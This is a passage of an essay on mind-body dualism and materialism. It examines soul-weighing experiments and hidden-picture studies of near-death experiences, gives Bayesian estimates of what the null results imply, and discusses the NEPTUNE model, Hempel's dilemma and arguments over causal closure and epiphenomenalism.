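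A fault in the scale is more likely. With the fifth patient, the beam stayed up for fifteen minutes after MacDougall removed the weights that had raised it. If a stuck beam suddenly came free, a gradual loss of weight might register all at once. The moment of death was also uncertain. The second patient stopped breathing eighteen minutes before the doctors were sure he was dead, and MacDougall could have linked a drop at any point in that interval to the soul. Psi Encyclopedia's *Soul Weighing Experiments* also mentions the tiny sample and poor controls.

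Still, the hypothesis was easy to test. A few dozen deaths on a good scale with no drop in weight would refute the claim that every soul weighs at least 10 grams and leaves within seconds of death. MacDougall protected the wider belief in survival by adding that finding no loss "would of course be no argument against continuing personality", since the soul might be weightless. But he counted a loss as evidence for survival, so he should have counted the absence of a loss as at least slight evidence against survival. He also accepted that a confirmed loss would show that the soul wasn't immaterial, so a materialist could have treated the soul as a new kind of physical object.

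### Why researchers hide pictures near the ceiling

More recent researchers have looked for information that only a soul outside the body could have picked up. Some people who survive a cardiac arrest remember a tunnel, a bright light, deep peace or a meeting with dead relatives. Martial, Fritz and colleagues report in *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences* (2025) that 10 to 23 per cent of survivors describe such a near-death experience. Some also have an out-of-body experience, in which they seem to look down at themselves from near the ceiling.

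Having a near-death experience is not much evidence for a soul, because brains also produce dreams and hallucinations. Believers put more weight on patients who correctly describe what happened while they were unconscious. But these patients may have heard or felt some of it, guessed, or learned about it from staff afterwards.

Placing a picture face up on a high shelf rules out most of these sources. Someone who never left the bed could only guess what it shows, but a soul near the ceiling would have a fair chance of seeing it, if souls can see.

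In the 1960s, the psychologist Charles Tart tested a healthy young woman he called Miss Z, who said she often left her body while asleep. On each of four nights, he put a random five-digit number on a shelf above her bed. Weiler, Pehlivanova and Cozzolino (2026), in *From laboratory targets to experiential authenticity*, recount that she woke on the last night and gave the correct number, 25132. Tart then tested Robert Monroe, who claimed to leave his body at will, but Monroe never got the number in eight sessions. No one identified a target in four further experiments.

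### AWARE and AWARE II

Sam Parnia, a doctor who studies resuscitation, used hidden pictures in his AWARE study, which enrolled patients from 2008 to 2012 at fifteen hospitals in Britain, the United States and Austria. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies*, each hospital put up 50 to 100 shelves where staff expected to treat cardiac arrests. The pictures on them included animals, religious symbols and newspaper headlines.

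Even so, 78 per cent of the arrests happened in rooms without a shelf. The two patients who remembered seeing and hearing their own resuscitation had both been in such rooms, so neither could have seen a picture.

One of the two was too ill for a further interview. The other, a man of 57, said he had watched from a corner of the room, heard an automated voice say "shock the patient", and seen a heavily built bald man in blue scrubs. Records confirmed that staff had used a defibrillator with a voice and that the bald man had been there. Parnia's team estimated that the patient had been aware for up to three minutes of the arrest. But he could have heard the voice from the bed, and he said the bald man had visited him the next day. *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation* (2014) concludes that 2 per cent of survivors, meaning these two people, showed "full awareness".

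In AWARE II, when a patient's heart stopped, researchers hurried to the bedside with a tablet that displayed a target picture towards the ceiling and headphones that played the names of three fruits. *AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023) reports the results from 25 hospitals. According to ScienceAlert, researchers tested 365 patients with the tablet and headphones.

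Because so few people survive a cardiac arrest, some of the same researchers turned to planned operations in which surgeons cool the body to about 20°C and stop the circulation. Ross, Jan and colleagues used the AWARE II tablet with 36 such patients (*Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, 2025).

| | AWARE | AWARE II | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 2,060 | 567 | 36, all planned |
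| Survivors interviewed | 140 of 330 | 28 of 53 | 35 |
| Near-death experiences | 9 | 6 | 1 possible |
| Target in place | About 22% of arrests | 365 arrests (64%) | 29 operations |
| Identified the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identified the sounds | Not tested | 1 | 3, by guessing |

The results for sounds are less impressive than they look. None of Ross's patients remembered hearing the fruits. When interviewers asked for the first three fruits that came to mind, three people correctly said apple, pear and banana, but these are among the first fruits anyone would think of. Ross and colleagues accept that this may be chance. They could check by asking the same question of people who never heard the recording. Even if a patient had heard the words, the sound came through headphones, so hearing it would be evidence of a working brain rather than of a soul outside the body.

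### How far the misses lower the odds

AWARE doesn't change the odds that dying patients can see from outside their bodies, because neither patient who reported looking down was in a room with a hidden picture. AWARE II can lower those odds, but how much depends on how many people could have given a correct answer.

The tablet was in use at 64 per cent of the arrests. If that also holds for the six people with near-death experiences, about four of them had a picture overhead. Suppose half of these four seemed to look down on the room, which leaves two. Let q be the probability that a soul in this position would notice the picture and that the patient would later remember and identify it. Assume also that each patient's result is independent and that without a soul nobody would identify the picture, even by luck. If k people all miss, the likelihood ratio for a soul that can see, against no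 such soul, is

(1 − q)ᵏ

| People who could have seen the picture | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |

With two people and q at 0.5, someone who began at even odds should lower the probability of a seeing soul to 20 per cent. With q at 0.1, they should lower it only to 45 per cent. The planned operations hardly change this, because the one possible near-death experience was a conversation with God about whether the patient would go to "the bad place or good place", with no mention of looking down on the operating theatre.

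At two useful cases per 567 arrests, lowering the odds by a factor of 20 would take about 1,400 arrests if q is 0.5 and about 8,200 if it is 0.1. AWARE II is a real failure for anyone who expected patients to read the screen easily, but only a small disappointment for anyone who expected them to look elsewhere. The weight of the result therefore depends heavily on which of these people expected before it came in.

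### Why nobody saw the picture

The missing shelves in AWARE are a good excuse because anyone could check which rooms had them, and because Parnia responded by designing a study that was more likely to fail if he was wrong.

He had also allowed beforehand for the possibility that patients would lose their memories. AWARE II included a test for implicit learning, in which people are influenced by something they can't consciously recall, but too few patients survived for the test to be much use. Memory loss could explain why most survivors remember nothing. It is a weaker explanation when someone remembers floating above the bed and watching the doctors but not the hidden picture, because she would have to have forgotten the picture while remembering the rest.

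Weiler and colleagues suggest that people outside their bodies have more important things to attend to than a researcher's picture. Tart suggested something similar after Monroe missed the number but described a visitor whom the technician had let into the building. Tart made his suggestion decades before AWARE II, so nobody invented the idea to rescue that study. But it did begin as an explanation of misses, and Tart's original experiment depended on people looking at the number when he asked them to.

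Anyone who accepts the explanation should use a low value of q from the start and expect few hits from future studies too. Weiler and colleagues propose testing the explanation by placing an object that matters to the participant beside some of the targets, which should draw her attention there. If participants then identified those targets more often than the others, that would be some evidence for the explanation.

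Their other suggestions are harder to test. They say that a participant may fail because she is anxious, lacks skill, or senses that the researcher is sceptical. They also say that parapsychologists who believe in extrasensory perception tend to get better results than sceptics, even without meeting the participants, and that this might be evidence of a non-local influence. Looser controls in the believers' experiments would explain the same pattern. And if a sceptic's doubts can stop the effect from a distance, a sceptic's failed experiment can't count as evidence against it.

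### What a hit would establish

If a patient in the next study correctly described the picture, the researchers would have to rule out ordinary explanations before treating the result as evidence of a soul. A nurse might have mentioned the picture while the patient could hear, or a shiny surface might have reflected the screen. Tart considered whether Miss Z could have seen her number reflected in a clock.

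The probability of guessing a five-digit number is one in 100,000. But if there was a 1 per cent chance that she could have learned the number by ordinary means, her success favours an out-of-body explanation by a factor of at most 100. A longer number wouldn't raise that limit, but more successes in different hospitals with different staff would strengthen the evidence, because the same leak couldn't explain them all.

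Weiler and colleagues recommend recording and timestamping what patients say before anyone checks it, and having neutral people do the checking. Greyson and others have published *The veridical Near-Death Experience Scale*, which rates how strong the evidence is that a patient perceived something real. These precautions also make sense for a hidden-picture study. They help less with old accounts, which may have been first written down long after the patient talked to the staff.

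The next difficulty is timing. A patient may remember an experience as happening while her heart was stopped, when it actually happened as she lost consciousness or woke up. A hidden screen could show a different picture every minute. If she described the picture from 3.42 pm, the researchers would know when the perception occurred and could look at the brain recording from that minute.

That recording might not be flat. In AWARE II, some patients showed normal brain rhythms as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, even though their brains were short of oxygen. *Lapses of the Heart*, a 2023 study of survivors, notes that after an arrest some parts of the brain may receive no blood while others receive more than usual, so local activity could continue for a while. An electrode strip on the forehead could easily miss this activity.

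Residual brain activity wouldn't explain the hit, because even a fully awake person can't see the top of a shelf from the bed. But it would undermine the claim that the patient perceived the picture without a working brain. Miss Z's brain was working normally, and Weiler and colleagues describe reports like hers as possible extrasensory perception, which a living brain might conceivably have. Materialists would have to revise what they believe about perception, but they could look for an unknown physical signal before accepting a soul.

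The best result for a dualist would be a series of correct descriptions of hidden targets from periods when the brain was inactive by every available measure, and none from periods when it was active. Even this would show only that something had gathered information and somehow passed it to the brain before the interview. It wouldn't show that whatever gathered the information was immaterial or immortal.

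### A physiological explanation and its critics

Martial's team has tried to explain near-death experiences without supposing that anything leaves the body. Their model, NEPTUNE, draws on some 300 papers, according to The Washington Post's *When patients see the line between life and death*. In the model, the blood supply fails first, so oxygen falls, carbon dioxide builds up and the blood becomes more acidic. Neurons then become easier to excite and release large amounts of several transmitters, which the brain lacks the energy to clear away.

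In suffocating rats, serotonin rose to 100 to 200 times its normal level. Martial and colleagues propose that in people serotonin calms through one type of receptor and produces visions through another, which psychedelics such as LSD also act on. They attribute the feeling of peace partly to endorphins and the vividness of the memory partly to noradrenaline. Out-of-body experiences may come from a disturbance of the temporoparietal junction, a brain region that helps track where the body is. Martial and colleagues also suggest that the whole response evolved from the way some animals feign death when a predator catches them.

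Much of this is extrapolation. Rats can't report whether they see a tunnel, and Martial and colleagues concede that nobody has found a biological signature of these experiences or knows exactly when they occur. IFLScience's *Not just hallucinations* quotes them admitting that they don't know which combinations of processes are necessary or sufficient. They left out dualist theories partly for lack of evidence, which is fair. Their other reason, that neuroscience takes it as a basic tenet that experience arises from the brain, won't persuade any dualist.

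Bruce Greyson and Marieta Pehlivanova, of the University of Virginia, are the best-known critics of the NEPTUNE model. In their 2025 chapter *Near-Death Experiences*, they consider whether these experiences challenge the assumption that consciousness ends at death. UVA Health's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say* summarises their objections to NEPTUNE. They say that neurological hallucinations usually involve one sense and soon fade, while near-death experiences can involve sight, sound, smell and touch, and people remember them for decades. They also say that when doctors stimulate the temporoparietal junction, patients don't see their own bodies from outside or feel free to move about.

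The second objection has some force, and Martial and colleagues accept that no study has fully reproduced the experience. The first is weaker. Martial and colleagues compare near-death experiences with those produced by the psychedelic DMT, and a placebo-controlled study found that the two overlap a great deal. Greyson and Pehlivanova also object that brain stimulation has never given anyone an accurate view of something hidden from their eyes. This is a problem for the model only if near-death experiences do give people such a view, and the hospital studies haven't found a case where one did.

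Other critics have questioned the model's terminology and its focus on the brain. In *Reply to ‘Perils and pitfalls of near-death experience research’* (2025), Martial and her colleagues agree that the points about terminology and method matter.

Parnia's own position is harder to classify. He and his co-authors suggest that a brain deprived of oxygen loses some of its usual inhibition, which activates dormant pathways and opens up "new dimensions of reality". The first part is a physiological claim, but electrodes can't test the second. Agudo, Fulco and Rivas (2024), in *Comments on the Results of the AWARE II Study*, point out that the brain activity came from patients other than the six who reported near-death experiences. Ross's three patients with memories had no usable recordings either. So these studies don't show what a person's brain was doing during a near-death experience. They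 can't establish that it was silent, as a dualist might claim, or that it was dreaming, as *The dying-moment dream hypothesis* (2026) proposes.

One part of NEPTUNE could be tested without waiting for a chance recording. Many antipsychotic drugs block the serotonin receptor that the model links to visions. If the model is right, survivors who were taking these drugs when their hearts stopped should report fewer visions than similar patients who weren't. If the visions come from a soul that has left the brain, the drugs should make no difference, unless they also affect what people remember afterwards.

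## Materialism held to the same standard

Even if many patients had described hidden pictures from a time when their brains were inactive, materialists might not have had to give up materialism. They could have found an equation for whatever carried the information and called that carrier physical. Critics of dualism object when dualists protect their view in this way, so it is fair to ask materialists what observation would show that they are wrong. The answer depends on what they mean by "physical".

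### Hempel's dilemma

In 1980 the philosopher Carl Hempel asked which physics people had in mind when they said that the language of physics could serve for all of science. They couldn't mean eighteenth-century physics, and today's physics will change too. Philosophers of mind have since turned his question into an objection to materialism, known as Hempel's dilemma. Gyenis (2025) sets it out step by step in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel’s dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*.

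If physical things are the ones current physicists recognise, materialism is probably false, because current theories are incomplete and physicists have repeatedly had to add things that nobody expected. The reasons it is false may have nothing to do with the mind. If physical things are instead the ones in some future theory, nobody knows what that theory will contain, and it could include minds. If the future theory is by definition the one that accounts for everything, then "everything is physical" is true whatever happens.

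If experimenters vindicated Beck and Eccles by finding that intentions make synapses release transmitter more often, physicists would measure the effect, write an equation for it and add it to their textbooks. If "physical" means whatever is in the finished textbooks, the mental force would then be physical, and the greatest success dualists ever had would count as a success for materialism. Something similar happened with gravity. In the early seventeenth century, the "mechanical philosophers" held that matter changes its motion only when other matter hits it. Newton's gravity broke that rule, and people came to think of it as a standard example of a physical force.

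Papineau accepts this consequence in *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993). He defines physics as the science of whatever is needed to fully explain some obviously physical effects, such as stones falling and the matter in people's arms moving. Physics is then complete by definition, and if people could move distant objects by willing it, acts of will would belong to physics.

Papineau agrees that nothing interesting follows from the definition alone. His substantial claim is that a full explanation of those effects won't need psychological categories. If it did, he says, physicists wouldn't need expensive particle accelerators, because they could find plenty of anomalies inside people's heads. That assumes the anomalies would be easy to find. On the earlier figures, detecting a rise of 0.001 in the probability of release at one synapse would take 80 hours of steady intention.

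Other materialists define materialism by current physics. *On Characterizing the Physical* (Wilson, 2005) discusses the argument of Andrew Melnyk, who grants that materialism defined this way is very likely false. He thinks people can still rate it as more probable than any rival yet formulated, which is how they often treat the best current scientific theories. Bokulich (2011), in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*, is more confident because he thinks mental processes lie well within the conditions physicists already understand. Carroll's argument about the Core Theory reaches the same conclusion. This definition makes materialism a risky claim in Popper's sense, since any new force in the brain would refute it.

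Dualists also need to know what "physical" means, because they claim that the mind isn't physical. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker argue in *Hempel's Dilemma* (2021) that the problem applies equally to dualism, and to any other theory whose account of what underlies experience may change. *Two construals of Hempel's dilemma* (2024) accepts that the general worry about theories changing applies this widely, but argues that a narrower version, based on the particular puzzles of current physics, is a problem for materialists and not for dualists.

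### Discoveries that would refute materialism

Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, defend defining "physical" as "not *sui generis* mental", which doesn't depend on the contents of any textbook. Something is *sui generis* mental if it is mental in its own right, and not because of the non-mental things that make it up. A pain can therefore be physical if it consists of something like neurons firing. A basic force that depended on people's intentions couldn't be physical, even if physicists studied it.

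Wilson combines this idea with an appeal to physics, counting something as physical if present or future physicists study it and it isn't fundamentally mental. Materialism would then be false if there were basic mental forces, or if whole brains had mental powers that nothing about their parts could explain. The table adds a third possibility, perception without a working brain, and gives a way to recognise each of the three.

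| Discovery | What experimenters would find | How a materialist might resist |
|---|---|---|
| A basic mental force | A synapse releases transmitter more often when someone intends to move, even when its calcium, recent impulses and chemical surroundings are the same | Some unmeasured physical cause goes with the intention |
| A mental power that only whole brains have | Neurons obey the known equations in a dish but depart from them in a waking brain, in a way that depends on what the person experiences | The equations leave out an ordinary effect of large networks |
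| Perception without a working brain | Patients repeatedly identify hidden pictures shown while their brains were inactive by every available measure | The electrodes missed some activity, and an unknown signal carried the information |

Wilson also mentions conscious particles, which would make materialism false too. But if they moved exactly as physicists expect, as Russellian panpsychists believe, nobody could ever discover that they were conscious.

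Resisting in these ways would be reasonable after one surprising result, but less so after many. *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* (Papineau, 2005) describes a stricter sense of "physical" that would help here. It requires physical causes to be of the same general kind as those in current physics, which are found throughout space and time and obey simple mathematical laws. A force that existed only in waking brains would fail this requirement even if no one had shown that it was mental.

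To show that the cause was mental, experimenters could vary the intention and the brain activity separately. Suppose the same rise in neurotransmitter release appeared whenever people meant to move, however different their brain activity was, and vanished when an electrode produced the same activity without the intention. People's intentions would then predict the rise better than any known physical measurement. A materialist could still propose a hidden physical property shared by all these people, but would need an independent way to detect it, just as Eccles needed to specify a minimum size for his effect.

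Gyenis instead compares theories by the observable differences they can capture. Roughly, psychology adds nothing to physics in this respect if any two situations that differ observably according to psychologists also differ observably according to physicists. Gyenis expects this to hold as physics changes, because later physical theories have tended to preserve the distinctions earlier ones drew and add finer ones. His view would have evidence against it if psychologists could predict a difference in behavior between two brains that physicists couldn't tell apart. But an epiphenomenalist could accept his whole proposal, so it captures only part of what most materialists believe.

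### Promises, attitudes and the historical record

In *The New Promissory Materialism*, a section of the 1977 book he wrote with Eccles, Popper complained that many materialists had accepted that materialism was untenable for the time being. Instead of defending it, they offered "the promise of a better world", in which brain research would have removed mental words from the language. Because the promise has no date, it can't be broken. The same complaint applies to materialists who answer the hard problem by saying that neuroscientists will one day close the explanatory gap. It doesn't apply to the claim that no basic mental force moves neurons, because that claim is about brains as they are now and an experiment could refute it.

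The philosopher Bas van Fraassen doubts that materialists have a definite claim. *The Causal Closure of What?* (Gabbani, 2013) quotes him as saying that whenever philosophers use some feature of physics to identify what is material, "Physics soon goes on to describe things that lack that feature". Materialists once held that matter was extended, impenetrable and deterministic. When physicists gave up these ideas, materialists did too, but they kept calling themselves materialists. Van Fraassen concludes that materialism is better understood as a stance, a cluster of attitudes that includes a commitment to let physics guide metaphysics. An observation can't refute a commitment, though it may lead someone to abandon it.

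Gabbani makes the related complaint that materialists call causal closure an empirical hypothesis but use it as a principle. If someone explains an action by a conscious thought, and nobody can restate the explanation in physical terms, materialists conclude that the explanation must be reducible or wrong, never that closure is false. Gabbani thinks everyday psychology already provides apparent counterexamples, since people correctly explain what they do by what they want, and nobody has a complete physical theory of wanting.

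These examples are weak evidence against closure. An identity theorist also expects people to explain a raised arm by a desire, because she thinks the desire is a brain process. Her failure to say exactly which process doesn't show that the desire isn't one. But Gabbani is right that nobody can use closure to dismiss every apparent exception and also cite the lack of exceptions as evidence for closure.

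The best reply to both men is that scientists once accepted mental forces and later changed their minds. Papineau describes this history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007). Leibniz saw that, under the mechanical philosophers' rule about collisions, a mind could not move matter. Newton's physics, which replaced theirs at the end of the seventeenth century, didn't limit the kinds of force there could be. Alongside gravity, magnetism and chemical forces, his early followers accepted mental forces and also "vital" forces, which were special to living things. They saw no conflict with physics.

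By the mid-nineteenth century, physicists had accepted the conservation of energy. Mental forces could still exist if they stored any energy they took and later gave it back. The phrase "nervous energy" comes from that idea. But such forces would have to follow strict laws, which worried Victorians who believed in free will.

The last step came from physiology. Over the twentieth century, researchers learned a great deal about nerve cells and the chemistry inside cells generally, and found no effects that needed forces unknown outside living bodies. By the 1950s most scientists had stopped believing in mental and vital forces, and philosophers began to publish arguments for materialism based on closure.

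People have treated materialism as a hypothesis. Its popularity has closely followed the evidence about forces, and scientists became more open to mental causes under Newtonian physics. We would expect neither if materialism were only an attitude. Spurrett (2017), in *Physicalism as an empirical hypothesis*, adds that the revisions materialists have accepted so far are all consistent with materialism, properly defined. Fields and quantum chance, for example, would have surprised Descartes, but neither is mental.

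*The Via Negativa* (2010) objects that this inductive argument begs the question in favour of materialism. It would if physiologists had assumed from the start that there were no mental forces, but according to Papineau, belief in them was still widespread in the nineteenth century. Montero and Papineau themselves raise a better question, which is whether physiologists would have noticed such forces if they existed. If not, failing to find them is little reason to think there are none, just as never seeing a bat in a cellar is little reason to think it has none if you have only visited by day.

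Suppose someone starts at even odds on whether mental forces exist. If physiologists had a 90 per cent chance of finding such forces by now, assuming they exist, the failure to find any should lower the probability to about 9 per cent. If the chance was only 10 per cent, the probability should fall to about 47 per cent. The failure is therefore strong evidence against a mind that visibly overrides individual neurons, but much weaker evidence against one that slightly shifts the odds at millions of synapses.

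Montero and Papineau reply that no other kind of investigation has found mental causes either. This is evidence against such causes only if some of those investigations would probably have found them if they existed. Montero and Papineau claim only that Hempel's dilemma doesn't undermine the evidence, not that they have settled how strong it is.

Gibb, in *Physical Determinability*, finds another gap in Papineau's case. Even if there is no mental energy, conservation laws imply closure only if a mind has to add or redistribute energy to have an effect. Gibb suggests that mental events are "double preventers", which stop something that would have stopped a physical cause from acting. Someone who distracts a guard helps a thief in this way, without giving the thief any energy. This avoids the objection from energy, but the proposal is still open to experiment, because if a mental event determines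 whether a physical cause succeeds, two brains in the same physical state could do different things.

### Letting simplicity decide

Even if closure is true, and nothing fundamentally mental ever moves a neuron, materialism doesn't follow, because epiphenomenalists also accept closure. Kleiner and Hartmann argued that no experiment can distinguish between theories that leave physical events unchanged. Papineau once hoped to argue that any mental difference must show up in some physical difference, since otherwise nobody could detect it. He now accepts that this doesn't refute epiphenomenalists, who also expect mental differences to show up in physical ones.

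Anyone who prefers identity theory therefore needs a reason that doesn't come from brain scans, and most materialists appeal to simplicity. In 1959 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called mental states that are distinct from brain states "nomological danglers", because they would hang from the laws of nature without helping to explain any behaviour. Papineau points out that epiphenomenalists believe in effects that cause nothing, and says there are no other examples in nature.

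Identity theory also explains more, at least about behaviour. If thirst is a brain process, it can be what sends someone to the fridge for a beer. An epiphenomenalist has to say that the feeling of thirst had nothing to do with it. Papineau calls epiphenomenalism the minimum price of rejecting materialism, and thinks it would force people to revise most of what they believe about human life. (An interactionist would pay a different price, by denying closure, but she could hope for evidence in return.)

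It is harder to say why the simpler of two theories should be more likely to be true when both predict the same things. Scientists have good reason to distrust a theory with many adjustable parts, since its supporters can make it fit nearly anything, including errors in the data. But that reason doesn't favour identity theory here, because identity theorists need a list of which brain process is which experience, and epiphenomenalists need an equally long list of which process causes which experience.

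Past successes, such as scientists' success in dropping vital forces, don't settle the matter either, because vital forces were supposed to have effects that physiologists could look for. Nobody can check how often people have been right to reject things that have no effects. Materialists can reply that everyone rejects such things anyway. Nobody waits for evidence against undetectable elves in the garden, and anyone who took them seriously would have to take countless other invisible creatures seriously too.

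Dualists answer that experience differs from the elves because nobody proposed it to explain something else. Each person knows of it from their own case, so it is part of the data, and simplicity is a reason to choose between theories only if they account for all the data. Chalmers compares experience with electric charge, which physicists accepted as a basic property in the nineteenth century after failing to explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms. They were right to add a basic property rather than keep a theory that left something out.

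This is a strong answer to illusionists, who deny the datum, but identity theorists accept the datum. Identity theorists leave the explanatory gap open, and so do epiphenomenalists, who have a law that certain brain processes cause pain but can't explain why the law holds. Chalmers can say that physicists are used to basic laws, whereas an identity that nobody could deduce from the physical facts would be unique. Papineau can object that epiphenomenalism also needs basic properties with no effects, which physicists are not used to.

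The comparison with charge helps Papineau more than Chalmers. Physicists added charge to their list of fundamental properties because it attracts and repels things, and without it they couldn't predict how a compass needle would swing near a live wire. Epiphenomenalists can't offer a prediction like that for experience. They can only ask people to consider their own pain and judge whether the description "a process in the brain" leaves anything out.
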